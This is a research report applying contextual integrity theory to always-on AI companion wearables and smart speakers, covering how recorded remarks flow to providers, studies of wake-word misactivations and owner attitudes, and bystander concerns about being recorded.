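# Privacy norms for always-on AI companions whose values the provider can change

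## What always-on companions are and how contextual integrity judges them

An always-on AI companion is a product that senses its surroundings without being summoned and that its maker intends for ongoing personal conversation. Most current companions are small microphones worn around the neck or on the wrist that connect to a phone app and an AI model on a remote server. The provider is the company that runs the companion and can remotely change its software, model and rules. The wearer is the person who owns and uses the device, even if it sits in a room. A bystander is anyone who has no agreement with the provider but whom the device records or draws conclusions about.

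An always-on companion combines a recording device, an old subject in privacy research, with software that steers its user, a newer one. Suppose a companion worn as a pendant records the wearer's brother saying at dinner that he is drinking again. The company that runs the pendant now has information about a man who never dealt with it, and it also decides what the pendant will later encourage the wearer to do about him. Under contextual integrity, a theory by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech in New York, privacy is intact when information flows according to the norms of the social context it came from. Secrecy would be a poor test of whether the companion's behavior is acceptable, because the brother wanted to tell somebody.

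### The devices at the end of 2026

The pendant from the start-up Friend fits the definition most closely. Its first version cost $129 and answered by text message. The second, which Campbell covered in *That AI Wearable You Don't Like Just Got Worse* (2026) at the end of July, has newer AI models and a speaker. According to The Next Web's *Everyone hated Friend’s AI necklace, so it came back*, it costs $249, listens all the time and replies aloud. It loses its memories of the wearer after 30 days unless the wearer pays $9.99 a month. Friend fixes the voice and personality, and has pledged never to push an update that erases who a companion has become. In its relaunch advertisement, two people confide very personal problems to their pendants. Scientific American's *AI’s next battleground is your body* reports that New Yorkers wrote "surveillance tool" across the first model's subway posters.

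Amazon's Bee also listens constantly but talks much less. Amazon bought the company in 2025 and relaunched the device in October 2026 for $75. *Bee Here Now*, by the technology columnist Siegler (2026), describes a wearable with no screen or speaker and one button, which turns it on and off. It listens to the wearer and everyone the wearer meets, then puts summaries and suggested actions in a phone app. It soon identified Siegler's relatives. When a hotel charged him for a drink he had not ordered, Bee's summary of his conversation with the bartender confirmed his memory of it. Whether Bee is a companion is debatable, since nobody converses with the device on the wrist. It belongs in this report because it is always listening and because its app, by suggesting what to do next, already influences the wearer's affairs.

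OpenAI's device is known only from reporting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, relays Bloomberg's account of a portable home speaker with a camera, other sensors, a rechargeable battery and parts that move on their own, so that it seems alive rather than like an object waiting to be addressed. It would also draw on personal information such as the owner's emails. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026) adds that it would be doughnut-shaped, the size of a hockey puck and priced between $300 and $400. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker*, gives 2027 as the expected date. These reports warrant some caution, since as late as 26 November, Edwards (2026), in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device*, wrote that it was not obvious what an OpenAI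 consumer device would look like or do.

Meta's Muse Charm, a pocket device with a small display, is a useful contrast because the wearer presses it once before asking for something, so sensing starts with an act that other people in the room might notice. Meta lists it at $299, with a button to get notified instead of a button to buy. The device can still bring things up unasked without listening all day. Meta's examples include an unprompted offer to book a cheaper flight to Rome and a reminder to bring the cake to a birthday party. Recordings can also be long, since one advertised use is taking live notes of a meeting.

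### The path of one remark

Most voice products handle sound in roughly the same order. The microphone turns the brother's sentence into a stream of numbers. The device holds the last few seconds of that stream in a buffer, a small area of working memory that it continually overwrites. At this point the only copy is on the wearer's chest, and it will be overwritten within seconds if nothing else happens.

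A small program then checks the buffer for speech and passes on audio containing any human voice, including the brother's. The equivalent program in an ordinary smart speaker passes audio on only when it detects a wake word, the phrase that summons the assistant.

Next, software turns the sound into a transcript, often with a label for each speaker, and where this happens determines who gets a copy. Tony Fadell, a former Apple executive who helped create the iPhone, speculated to Edwards that OpenAI's hardware might be like a smartphone without a screen, sending its sensor data through the wearer's phone to AI agents in the cloud, or maybe to an app on the phone itself. If the phone does the transcribing and runs the model, the copies can stay with the wearer. If servers do this work, the provider receives the audio or the text, and so may the firm that rents out the servers and any contractor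 that supplies the transcription.

On the server, the provider's software combines the transcript with a system prompt and anything it retrieves from memory. The system prompt is the standing instructions the provider gives the model before the user says anything, and memory is the store of facts about the wearer and others that the companion uses in later conversations. The model then computes a response to this combined text. Its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, determine how it responds to a given input. A provider that licenses its model from another developer may also send all this text to that developer. Server logs can hold a further copy, which engineers may be able to open.

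Then the software selects what to store. From an hour of talk, it may keep one dated line saying that the brother has relapsed. That line is far smaller than the recording and far easier to search, and it can outlast both the audio and the transcript. It is stored in the wearer's account, where the brother cannot read it but the wearer can, as can anyone who breaks into the account or obtains a court order for it. Under Friend's pricing, how long a note like this lasts would depend on whether the wearer keeps subscribing.

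The output comes last. A pendant with a speaker may answer immediately, so everyone within earshot hears its response to the remark. An app may show a summary after dinner. Or the companion may produce nothing until Thursday, when it sends an unprompted message suggesting a call to the brother. By then, deleting the original recording would achieve little, because the transcript, the memory and the message exist separately.

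### Constant sensing and control over values

This sequence depends on two properties of the companion. The first is constant sensing, which means the device collects remarks before anyone has decided they are worth collecting. The second is the provider's control over the companion's values, meaning its stable tendencies in what it recommends, approves, refuses and brings up. In this sense, a companion that reliably urges its wearer to confront relatives has different values from one that reliably urges patience, whether or not either has inner convictions. A retuning is any change the provider makes to the values of a companion already in use, whether through the system prompt, the weights or some other route.

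A smart speaker with a wake word has the first property in a weakened form. Its microphone is on all day and its software examines every sound, but it is designed to send audio to the company only after it detects the wake word. Sometimes it starts recording because it mistakes another sound for the wake word, which is called a misactivation. Technically, the speaker has the second property in full, since the company can update it and the servers behind it overnight. But if an older speaker only sets timers and plays songs, the company can change which shop or news service it favours and little else. Once the company puts a conversational model behind the same microphone, it can change far more about how the speaker behaves, even though the device looks the same.

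Muse Charm is the reverse case because the wearer still has to summon it, but it acts as a full adviser. The wearer may choose the agent's name, look and voice, but this does not by itself give them control over what it recommends.

The two properties also reinforce each other. In *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, Register, Khan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways in which conversational AI can reduce privacy. It can acquire new kinds of information in more social settings, and it can pass that information on to companies and other third parties. They argue that such systems are distinctive because people treat them somewhat as they treat each other, and so may disclose more. They base this claim on an emerging empirical literature and state it tentatively. If they are right, a provider that makes its companion warmer will probably collect more information, even with the same microphone.

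### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

Nissenbaum's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) addresses surveillance in public, such as closed-circuit television and shopper cards. The usual theories of privacy had trouble explaining why anyone should object to the collection of facts that were already on view. Nissenbaum borrows from the political philosopher Michael Walzer the idea that social life divides into spheres with their own rules. Gathering information has to suit the context's norms of appropriateness, and passing it on has to obey the context's norms of distribution. Zimmer's *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) illustrates the first requirement with a medical visit, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not of one's salary. At the dinner table, norms of appropriateness allow a wide range of subjects, including a relapse,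 but norms of distribution forbid the wearer to repeat it at work.

The full theory came six years later in the book *Privacy in Context*. Excerpts hosted online by Internet2, a networking consortium of American universities, define a context as a structured social setting with its own activities, roles, relationships, norms and purposes. Health care, education and voting are standard examples. A set of lecture slides by Nissenbaum (2013) lists social and home life as one context and the commercial marketplace as another, and the dinner belongs partly to both once a company's device is on the table. Nissenbaum (2019) explains in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that places are often associated with contexts but do not define them. Roles, activities and purposes define a context, so the kitchen setting does not settle which norms apply to the dinner.

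An information flow is any passage of information from one party to another, and five parameters describe it:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, the condition under which the information passes, such as in confidence, with consent, by sale or by legal order

Nissenbaum insists on filling in all five parameters. People who leave one out tend to miss what a technology has changed. In her example, a video camera in the street may capture the same subject and type of information that any passer-by could see, but we can see a passer-by in return and not the camera's operator. The camera therefore removes a transmission principle of reciprocity, which people overlook when they defend it by comparing it to a passer-by. Telling one person a fact also doesn't make it free for anyone to share, because a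 different recipient makes a different flow. In one of her illustrations, which is close to the dinner, we are angry when a good friend tells others the details of our troubled marriage, though we told the friend ourselves.

The transmission principle gives readers the most trouble of the five, partly because it often goes unstated. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) drew out such principles by searching interviews with 54 people about fitness trackers for remarks of the form "this flow is fine if". The conditions people attached included need, notice, consent, getting something in return and secrecy. One person was comfortable with a doctor knowing the data but less so with "it being in a file", a condition Kumar and colleagues call ephemerality. They present the exercise as a demonstration of method,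 so it doesn't show how common that feeling is. But ephemerality is plainly a condition of most talk at dinner, though people don't state it because until recently they didn't need to.

Fitness trackers are also an easier case because the person being measured (the subject) is usually the person who decides to share the data (the sender). With a companion, the subject and sender are different people whenever someone other than the user speaks.

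The five parameters cover where information goes and on what terms, but not what the recipient then does with it. This is a considerable gap for a product whose provider can decide, months after a user makes a remark, to use it differently. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth parameter for use, and in 2019 she wrote that she was increasingly persuaded it might be necessary.

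### The decision heuristic

To judge a new practice, Nissenbaum gives a heuristic of nine steps:

1. Describe the practice as a set of information flows.
2. Identify the social context, at a familiar level such as health care.
3. Identify the subjects, senders and recipients.
4. Identify the transmission principles.
5. Find the established norms and note where the practice departs from them.
6. Make a first assessment. A departure counts as a prima facie violation, that is, a violation unless further argument defeats the charge.
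7. Consider harms, threats to autonomy, and effects on power, fairness and equality.
8. Consider how the practice bears on the purposes and values of the context itself.
9. Recommend for or against it.

The first six steps favour existing practices. Nissenbaum concedes this but defends it because an established norm usually reflects a settlement among many interests, so the burden of proof should fall on the new practice. She also concedes that critics may find this naive, since some norms are entrenched because they suit the powerful. The later steps allow a new practice to be justified even if it breaks an established norm. For example, laws that require doctors to report certain diseases to public health officials breach patient confidentiality, but the practice is still judged acceptable because it serves the ends of health care.

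*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, sets out a shorter version that replaces the single verdict of the sixth step with three possible outcomes. A flow may conform to the relevant norm, breach it, or fall into a lacuna, where no existing norm covers it. If the flow conforms, the analysis stops. Breaches and lacunae both go on to evaluation. The third outcome is useful here because much of what companions do has no precedent.

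### Four flows from one dinner

The brother's sentence can create at least four flows. The two on the right of the table are hypothetical and don't describe any particular company's practice.

| | Brother to wearer | Table to provider | Provider to human reviewers | Provider to advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The brother | The brother, and whoever answers him | The same people | The brother, or the household |
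| Sender | The brother | The wearer, by way of the pendant | The provider | The provider |
| Recipient | His sibling | A company that sells a service | Staff or contractors who check the system's work | A business with something to sell |
| Type of information | A relapse, in his own words | His words, his voice, and what software infers from them | An extract of audio or transcript | An inferred trait, such as alcohol trouble in the family |
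| Transmission principle | In confidence, and off the record | Terms that the wearer accepted; no notice to the brother | The provider's internal rules | Payment |
| Existing norm | Covers and permits it | Forbids it on a strict reading; otherwise none applies | None fits | Covers and forbids it |

The first flow is ordinary in a family. The brother chose whom to tell and when, and siblings understand without saying so that such things stay between them. Kumar and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a woman tells a close friend about a miscarriage and assumes the friend won't repeat it.

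The flow to the advertiser is nearly as easy to judge. The family's norm of confidence excludes outsiders, including buyers of marketing data. Passing on only a category instead of the brother's remark still breaks the norm, because the category can reveal what he said. Nissenbaum's 2019 article describes such inferences as part of a food chain, in which higher-order data is derived from lower-order data. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison, in which a priest says at a party that the first person to confess to him admitted to a murder. Another guest then arrives and says he was the first person to confess to the priest. The others can identify the murderer only by combining the two statements. An analyst should therefore treat an inference as a separate type of information and ask whether it may go to the recipient, which in this case it may not.

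It is harder to find a norm for human reviewers. The nearest familiar practice is recording customer service calls to check quality, but those callers have rung the company and hear a notice first, while the brother has done neither. Norms about employees who handle confidential files fit somewhat better, but they apply only if the employer had a proper claim to the file. So no established norm covers this flow, and our evaluation of it depends largely on our evaluation of the flow before it.

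The remaining flow is from the table to the provider, and the other two depend on it. Contextual integrity gives little support to the objection that nothing has happened yet if only machines have handled the sentence. The provider is a party, it now has the information, and it can act on it through the companion without any employee reading a line. Register and colleagues describe the position behind this objection by distinguishing weak access, the acquisition of personal information, from strong access, which requires that some subject perceive or understand it. A number of philosophers hold that only strong access affects what is valuable about privacy in itself.

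Whether the flow breaches a norm or is simply not covered by one depends on how we describe the recipient. If the provider is a company like any other, the wearer has passed a family confidence to an outsider. If the pendant is more like a diary, in which people have always written about other people's troubles, no norm clearly forbids the flow. The first description is better because the pendant, unlike a diary, sends what it records to a company. But the heuristic calls for evaluation either way, so the choice of description matters little.

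In terms of interests, the wearer gains a reminder to ring the brother, a record of what he said, and perhaps sensible advice at midnight when no friend is awake. The brother may benefit from these too. But a company he has no dealings with holds a fact about his health in an account he can neither inspect nor correct, and he cannot weigh the risk because he does not know about it. The provider also gains power relative to the household, because it learns far more about the household than the household learns about it.

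The purposes of the context matter even more. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their medical information will go may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's. The same argument applies to a family at dinner, since one purpose of a family is to let its members admit to trouble and get help. A brother who suspects that the pendant is listening may say he is fine, and his family then won't learn that he needs help, even if no data leaks or reaches an advertiser. This is a prediction by analogy, and we need evidence to know how often people hold back around such devices.

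The recommendation for the flow described in the table should be negative, mainly because most of the benefit is available without it. A wearer who wants advice can tell the companion about the brother after dinner, or press a button and ask. The wearer, who knows the brother, then decides what to pass on and how much, much as people do when they consult a friend about a relative. Family norms have always left some room for that. Constant sensing adds the remarks the wearer would have forgotten or chosen not to repeat. A provider that wants to keep this added benefit can alter the flow's parameters. It can change the recipient by processing speech on the wearer's phone, the type of information by discarding what other people say unless the wearer saves it, or the transmission principle by having the wearer ask the brother first.

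## What smart speakers showed about listening and expectations

Smart speakers are the closest well-studied precedent for always-on companions. Amazon released the first Echo in November 2014, and researchers later studied how often such speakers record by mistake, what owners understand about the recordings, and which uses of those recordings people accept. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2021, when the devices mainly took short commands. Its descriptions of the products are now out of date, but it is still good evidence of how households live with a microphone that a company controls.

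### How wake words work and why they misfire

In simplified terms, a smart speaker's wake-word detector is a small model that keeps estimating how closely the last moment of sound resembles "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". When the estimate passes a threshold, the speaker lights up and starts sending audio.

Raising the threshold makes the speaker more likely to miss the wake word when its owner mumbles or calls from the next room, while lowering it makes the speaker more likely to wake to similar-sounding words. Software on the company's servers can often detect that nobody was addressing the speaker, but only after the audio has reached those servers.

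Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, ran the first repeatable experiments on these misactivations. They put seven speakers with assistants from Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft in a cabinet and played them 134 hours of dialogue from twelve television shows, about a million words. They ran the test twice in the United States and twice in Britain. A camera watched for the speakers' lights, a router recorded their internet traffic, and the subtitles showed whether a character had said the wake word.

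The study's headline rate of 0.95 misactivations an hour is a maximum, from one model of Echo Dot, set to wake to "Echo", during one show. Across all twelve shows, the speaker that misfired most did so at 54 distinct points, or about once every two and a half hours of dialogue. Most of these recordings lasted a few seconds, but on Apple's HomePod one in ten lasted ten seconds or more, long enough for the brother to say that he is drinking again.

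Phrases mistaken for wake words included "pickle" and "head coach" for "Echo", "I messed up" for "Alexa" and "I'm sorry" for "Hey Siri". The last two are likely to come up when somebody confesses to a relapse. Most misactivations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeat playings, so an owner could not avoid them by learning a list of words. Dubois and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency comes from random noise in the conversion of sound to data, and perhaps from detectors that change in response to the sound they receive. They also noticed more errors with Spanish dialogue, heavy accents and low voices, so the risk is probably higher in some households than in others.

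They found no sign of deliberate eavesdropping or secret wake words. For the Amazon and Google speakers, the companies' activation logs, which owners can check, matched the camera footage in at least 96% of cases. Four times a speaker lit up but no log entry appeared, and in three of those cases the network traffic suggested that it had sent audio.

Television is an imperfect stand-in for family talk, so data from real homes is a useful check. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) asked owners to listen to recordings that Amazon or Google had stored from their speakers. Over 10% were unintentional recordings of noise, television, or people who were not addressing the device. The true share was probably higher, because the researchers had already screened out recordings that the assistants had marked as errors.

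### What owners knew and did

Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 owners in February 2019. To avoid asking about privacy in the abstract, they wrote a browser extension that fetched each person's stored recordings and played up to five at random, with questions about each. Of the owners, 48.3% knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely, 41.4% thought the companies kept them only for a while, and 4.3% thought the companies kept nothing. Most (56%) did not know that they could look at past recordings. Verdict reports a similar result from a YouGov poll, in which 41% knew that owners could access their recordings.

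Once they knew, many owners disliked the arrangement. They found it acceptable to store 90.8% of the recordings they heard for a week, but only 57.7% for a year. Among those who wanted a fixed limit, the median was 28 days. More than three quarters said they would turn on automatic deletion if the company offered it. Yet few had used the controls they already had, and about two thirds of the 28 people who knew they could delete recordings had never done so.

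In *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub help explain this gap. In the summer of 2017 they asked 17 owners to keep a diary for a week, then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered getting a speaker and decided against it. No owner mentioned privacy as a reason for where they put the speaker, and most chose a central spot where it would hear them best. Eleven knew about the button that mutes the microphone, but only two used it, and the more frequent user did so to stop a child playing with the speaker. Several owners pointed out that walking over to press a button defeats the purpose of a hands-free device. Others did not trust the button and said they would unplug the speaker instead.

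Most owners also knew about the log of past recordings, which the company had presented as a privacy control, but they treated it as entertainment or as a record of other people. One checked what house sitters had asked while the family was away. Another wanted to keep the children's voices forever, like baby pictures. In these homes, the log let the account holder listen to recordings of everyone else.

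Asked why they were not worried, the owners mainly said that they were too uninteresting for anyone to listen to and that recording everything would take impossible amounts of storage and computing. The second reason was already weak in 2017, since a company could record a few chosen people continuously even if it could not record everyone. It fails for a pendant whose maker sells continuous listening as the main feature.

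### Advertising based on Alexa use

Most of the people Lau and colleagues interviewed said they would be uncomfortable if a company used their voice commands to target advertisements. One owner was reassured because they had never seen an advertisement that only their smart speaker could have prompted. This was weak evidence, because people usually cannot tell from an advertisement on a website which device supplied the information used to target it.

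In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) tested the question from outside Amazon. They set up ten Echo speakers with separate Amazon accounts. For each of nine speakers, they invented a user with one interest, such as fashion, pets or health, then installed the 50 most reviewed Alexa apps in that category and had a synthetic voice speak sample commands. The tenth speaker, with no apps and no commands, was the control. They then visited popular websites while logged in to each account and recorded the advertisements and the prices that advertisers bid to show them, because advertisers tend to bid more for visitors they know something about.

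Installing the apps made no clear difference to the bids, but after the spoken commands, six of the nine invented users attracted significantly higher bids than the control. For the pet owner, the median bid was about five times as high. The researchers also requested Amazon's files on the accounts, as any customer can, and found fashion and beauty listed among the fashion account's interests. The paper's figure of bids up to 30 times higher deserves less weight because it compares the top bids for the health account with the control's average, and the health account's bids were not significantly higher overall.

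Amazon based this targeting on records of which apps people used and how. Iqbal and colleagues accept that it did not directly use voice recordings for advertising at the time. Under contextual integrity, that distinction matters little, because a command given to get an answer had still become a different type of information, an inferred interest, which Amazon used for a different purpose. Amazon had not clearly stated this in its policies. After the researchers published a draft, it changed its Alexa pages to say that it used such data to target advertisements.

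### How acceptance depends on the recipient and the condition

After owners heard each recording, Malkin and colleagues asked them about several possible uses of it. Because the recording stayed the same, differences in an owner's answers reflect how it would be used.

| What happens to the recording | Share of recordings for which owners found this unacceptable |
|---|---|
| A computer program checks quality for the company | 15.3% |
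| An employee checks quality for the company | 31.3% |
| The company keeps it forever | 47.4% |
| The company uses it for its own promotional offers | 48.7% |
| The company uses it for features that other firms power | 49.7% |
| The company uses it for other firms' promotional offers | 64.6% |

Smart speaker owners objected twice as often to a person processing their recordings as to a program doing so, even when the company and the purpose were the same. They objected to the program for about one recording in seven. These results bear on the philosophical dispute over whether information affects privacy when only machines process it.

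Two larger surveys systematically varied the parameters of contextual integrity. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) combined lists of senders, recipients, types of information and transmission principles into 3,840 information flows. One flow might be a door lock reporting to its manufacturer when its owner is home, on condition that the manufacturer keeps this confidential. They asked 1,731 American adults, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, how acceptable the flows were. On average, respondents found it unacceptable for a device to send information outside the home unless the owner had consented. They objected especially to advertising, indefinite storage, and flows to internet service providers and social media accounts. They also cared whether the information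 suited the device, and found a fitness tracker that sent audio much less acceptable than one that sent exercise data.

*Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Abdi, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to voice assistants with 1,738 participants. The possible recipients of the data ranged from partners, housemates and neighbors to the assistant's provider, outside app makers, advertising agencies and the police. The conditions included notice, anonymity, confidentiality, limited storage and a right to review or delete the data. Acceptance depended most on the details of the data flow, such as who received the data and under what conditions. Only a few personal factors affected acceptance, and their effect was smaller. This supports using the word "norms", because if acceptance depended mainly on how private a person was, it would be hard to speak of a shared standard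 that a company could breach.

A newer survey covers the conclusions an AI model draws about someone, which are central to a companion and which neither earlier survey addressed. *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026) summarizes this work by Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi, who presented 598 people with short scenarios. The scenarios varied the type of information, the recipient (such as an advertiser, a technology firm or a medical team), and whether the AI output described the person's present, near future or more distant future. Participants found it more appropriate to pass on outputs close to the present than outputs about the distant future, particularly when these concerned identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of the closer outputs.

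For the dinner, this suggests that people would judge "he is drinking again" and "he will probably lose his job within two years" differently, even if a companion derived both from the same sentence and sent them to the same recipient. The researchers framed the outputs as serving the public interest, so the results don't show how people would react to a company that makes such predictions to sell a product.

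### What changed after people had bought the speakers

Owners' judgments about data flows matter more because those flows can change after purchase. With smart speakers, the flows changed several times, or owners found out that they had always been different from what they had believed.

In 2019, Bloomberg, The Guardian and the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS revealed that Amazon, Google and Apple had people listen to voice clips to improve their software, according to Comparitech's *A complete guide to smart speaker privacy*. Malkin and colleagues ran their survey shortly before the public knew, so their figure of 31.3% reflects what owners thought of human review before they had reason to believe it was happening and before the scandal could influence their answers.

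In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely and had not fully honored parents' requests to delete them. Amazon disputed this but paid $25 million to settle the case. In the 2019 survey, 13.5% of the owners who wanted to delete at least one recording gave a child's voice as a reason, even though the children had mostly asked for the same ordinary things as the adults. Apple denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $95 million to settle a US class action over recordings Siri made after activating by accident.

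Some changes favored the owners. After the 2019 survey, Google let people choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, and Amazon added a voice command that erased the day's recordings. Both required owners to find and enable a setting, which most don't do. Almost half of the people surveyed had also wanted a limit shorter than three months.

By contrast, Amazon removed the option to process voice commands on the device from 28 March 2025, as it added generative AI to Alexa, according to Comparitech. An owner who had bought the speaker partly for that option still had the same hardware, but had lost a condition on which their information flowed. In 2017, one person told Lau and colleagues that they would not buy a speaker because company agreements are "subject to change unalterably at any time". Owners mostly trusted that the companies would protect them because it was in the companies'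 own interest.

### Why people object and keep the speaker

Part of the puzzle comes from comparing different people, since the most worried often don't buy a speaker. *Feature Creep or Just Plain Creepy?* cites a survey of 1,160 people by Liao and colleagues (2019), in which users had fewer privacy concerns than non-users and more confidence in Amazon and Google. In a survey of more than 1,000 US adults reported by the trade publication Voicebot (2020), 1 in 3 consumers cited privacy as a reason to avoid smart speakers, but concern had also risen among owners. Some people still object to some of what the device does and keep it plugged in, which researchers have explained as ignorance, resignation or real acceptance.

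Ignorance can't fully explain why owners did so little to protect their privacy. Some did misunderstand storage, and almost a quarter of those in Malkin's survey said they would now take steps to protect themselves because of what the survey had told them. Even careful readers would have missed some practices, since the companies did not clearly disclose human review or advertising based on Alexa use until outsiders exposed them. But nearly all the owners in Lau's interviews knew about the recording logs, and only one had deleted anything. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity* (2021), a project report on the research site CPS-VO, describes a similar result from an experiment with a mock store for voice apps. Over half of the participants gave privacy as a reason for preferring one version of the store, yet most never looked at the permissions of the apps they installed.

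Resignation means that people disapprove but see no use in resisting. Two of the 17 owners in Lau's interviews fit this description closely. Both had carefully avoided the large technology companies until the alternatives took too much time. Five others said they were comfortable trading privacy for convenience but also regretted how much privacy technology had eroded. In Shore Ingber and Andalibi's survey, people who were more resigned about digital privacy rated the flows of AI outputs as less appropriate, the opposite of what one would expect if resignation were a form of approval. The finding is a correlation and does not concern speakers, but it is a reason not to treat continued use as consent to everything the company does.

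Owners also genuinely accepted some uses of their recordings. People mostly asked their speakers for music, the weather and timers. Owners accepted processing by a computer for 72.8% of the recordings they heard, and many described the contents as too dull to matter. Some wanted the company to keep the recordings so that the assistant would understand them better.

The explanations fit together if each applies to a different flow of data. Owners accept the flow they bought the speaker for, which sends a command to the company and returns an answer. They often don't know what happens to the data next, such as permanent storage or profiling for advertisers. When they learn of it, they tend to object, but the only complete remedy is to give up the first flow too, and many don't want to lose a convenient kitchen timer and radio. This reading rests on small samples, and Malkin's excluded anyone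 too cautious to install a researcher's browser extension. It still explains the evidence better than the idea that people don't mean it when they say they care about privacy.

### What changes when the wake word goes

A companion has no wake word, so it needs another way to tell when it should be listening. Malkin, Wijesekera and colleagues raised this problem early, in *Use Case*, a short 2018 paper on assistants that listen passively. They asked how a person could mark some conversations as open to an app and others as private, and whether a conversation might suit one app and not another. They also asked whether a conversation can belong to two contexts at once, and what follows if the people in it understand the context differently. At the dinner, the wearer may see the talk as something worth remembering with the pendant's help, while the brother sees it as a private moment between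 siblings.

Their most basic question was which transmission principles apply. The wake word supplied one, despite its errors, because audio was meant to go to the company only when somebody asked for it. It also gave misactivation a meaning, since a recording can be a mistake only if there is a rule about when to record. A pendant that picks up the brother's confession is working as its maker intended, so anyone who objects has to object to the design.

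Always-on companions also capture far more than smart speakers do. If a speaker activates by mistake once an hour, the worst rate that Dubois and colleagues measured, and records for ten seconds each time, it captures less than 0.3% of the hour. A companion that listens constantly captures the whole hour, so better wake-word detection, the remedy that suited speakers, does not protect people near a companion pendant.

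Some lessons from smart speakers carry over well to always-on companions because they don't seem to depend on a wake word. Most people leave settings as they find them, so a companion's defaults will determine how long it keeps what it hears. People will rarely use an off switch if the product is valuable only while it is on, which is a weakness of Bee's single button. People care who receives their data and what it is used for, and they object most to advertising. A provider can also change the conditions long after the sale, as Amazon did.

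The favorable figures transfer less well to companions. Owners accepted a good deal because they were judging requests for songs and timers, which reveal little about anyone. A day of conversation includes quarrels, diagnoses and other people's secrets, so people would probably be less accepting of a companion's recordings. The surveys also treated advertising as the main way a company might use what it hears to influence people. They did not cover a device that gives different advice because of what it heard or because its maker had changed its instructions. Apthorpe's and Abdi's surveys both asked only about information concerning the owner or the person talking to the assistant, so they left out anyone else being discussed, such as a brother.

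## Bystanders: people recorded by someone else's device

A bystander like the brother has no agreement with the provider and has never been shown its terms. Without an account for the device, he has no settings to change and no log to check. He often does not know what the device is or that it is on. An Amazon account he opened to buy books changes little, because he never agreed to anything about his sibling's wristband.

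Some bystanders are not present. If the brother mentions that his boss drinks too, the companion can store that fact about the boss, who is at home across town and would not notice a light or warning at the table.

### Two studies from 2014

Research on bystanders picked up when Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, reached its first users in 2013. *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno, 2014) describes a study in which one researcher sat in Seattle cafés wearing a mock-up of such glasses, with a camera that did not work, while another interviewed nearby customers. Of the 31 people interviewed, 16 were indifferent to being around the device, 12 reacted negatively and one positively, and a few gave more than one reaction. Eleven had not particularly noticed the glasses, although the researchers had tried to choose people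 who seemed to have seen them.

Seventeen bystanders wanted the wearer to ask before recording them, but some of them thought this impractical or felt helpless to insist. Half said the glasses were subtler than a raised phone. Several judged the risk by their impression of the wearer. One woman trusted the man in the glasses because he was an individual rather than a government or a large corporation. Her reasoning fails for an AI companion because a corporation receives what the device hears, even though an individual wears it.

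In *Privacy Behaviors of Lifeloggers using Wearable Cameras*, Hoyle, Templeman and colleagues (2014) studied the same encounter from the wearer's side. They gave 36 students at Indiana University a smartphone to wear around the neck for a week. It took a photograph every five minutes during the day, and the student could pause it or delete up to the last hour of photographs. No student reported a conflict with a bystander, 26 described positive interest from bystanders, and 24 said nobody had asked them to stop recording. One roommate disliked the camera enough to avoid the wearer until the study ended.

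These results are more favorable than a companion's maker could expect. The phone hung from a bright red lanyard with a sticker to notify people of the photography, it kept no recordings of speech, and the university told students not to wear it in dorm rooms without the consent of the others there. Hoyle and colleagues also heard about bystanders only from the wearers, who may not have noticed someone quietly leaving the room. Still, some students found sensible ways to ask. One professor held a class vote on the camera, and two students got agreement from the members of their sorority houses.

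### Wearers and bystanders of camera glasses compared

Neither study could compare bystanders and wearers directly. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared them using parallel surveys in China of 293 bystanders and 232 wearers. Fewer than a quarter of the wearers had used camera glasses, and the rest were potential buyers. Everyone read six scenes (a street, a mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym) and answered on seven-point scales.

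On average, wearers rated recording as more reasonable than not in every scene, from 5.92 on a street with travel companions to 4.17 among strangers in a gym. Bystanders were more worried than wearers overall (5.07 against 4.59). The difference was largest at the private party among friends, the scene closest to the dinner. Wearers may assume that friendship makes recording acceptable, while their friends would like a say in whether they are recorded.

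The researchers then compared the protections bystanders expected with those wearers would offer. Across all scenes, two differences were statistically significant. Bystanders wanted more control over whether the recording was passed on, and they wanted wearers to ask first. These gaps were widest among strangers in the gym and smaller among people who knew each other.

Between 65% and 90% of bystanders, depending on the scene, said they would take some defensive action. Most would avoid the camera, and between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop. Turning away doesn't keep a microphone from recording, so the equivalent at dinner is to say less. These answers make it more plausible that the brother would hold back, though they don't measure how often people do.

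These were also stated intentions, from a highly educated sample whose bystanders were recruited through university mailing lists. The Indiana students, by contrast, met almost no open resistance. Part of the difference must come from the devices and the countries. But people also tend to object more readily in a questionnaire than in front of a friend, so a wearer who hears no complaints has learned little about whether anyone minds.

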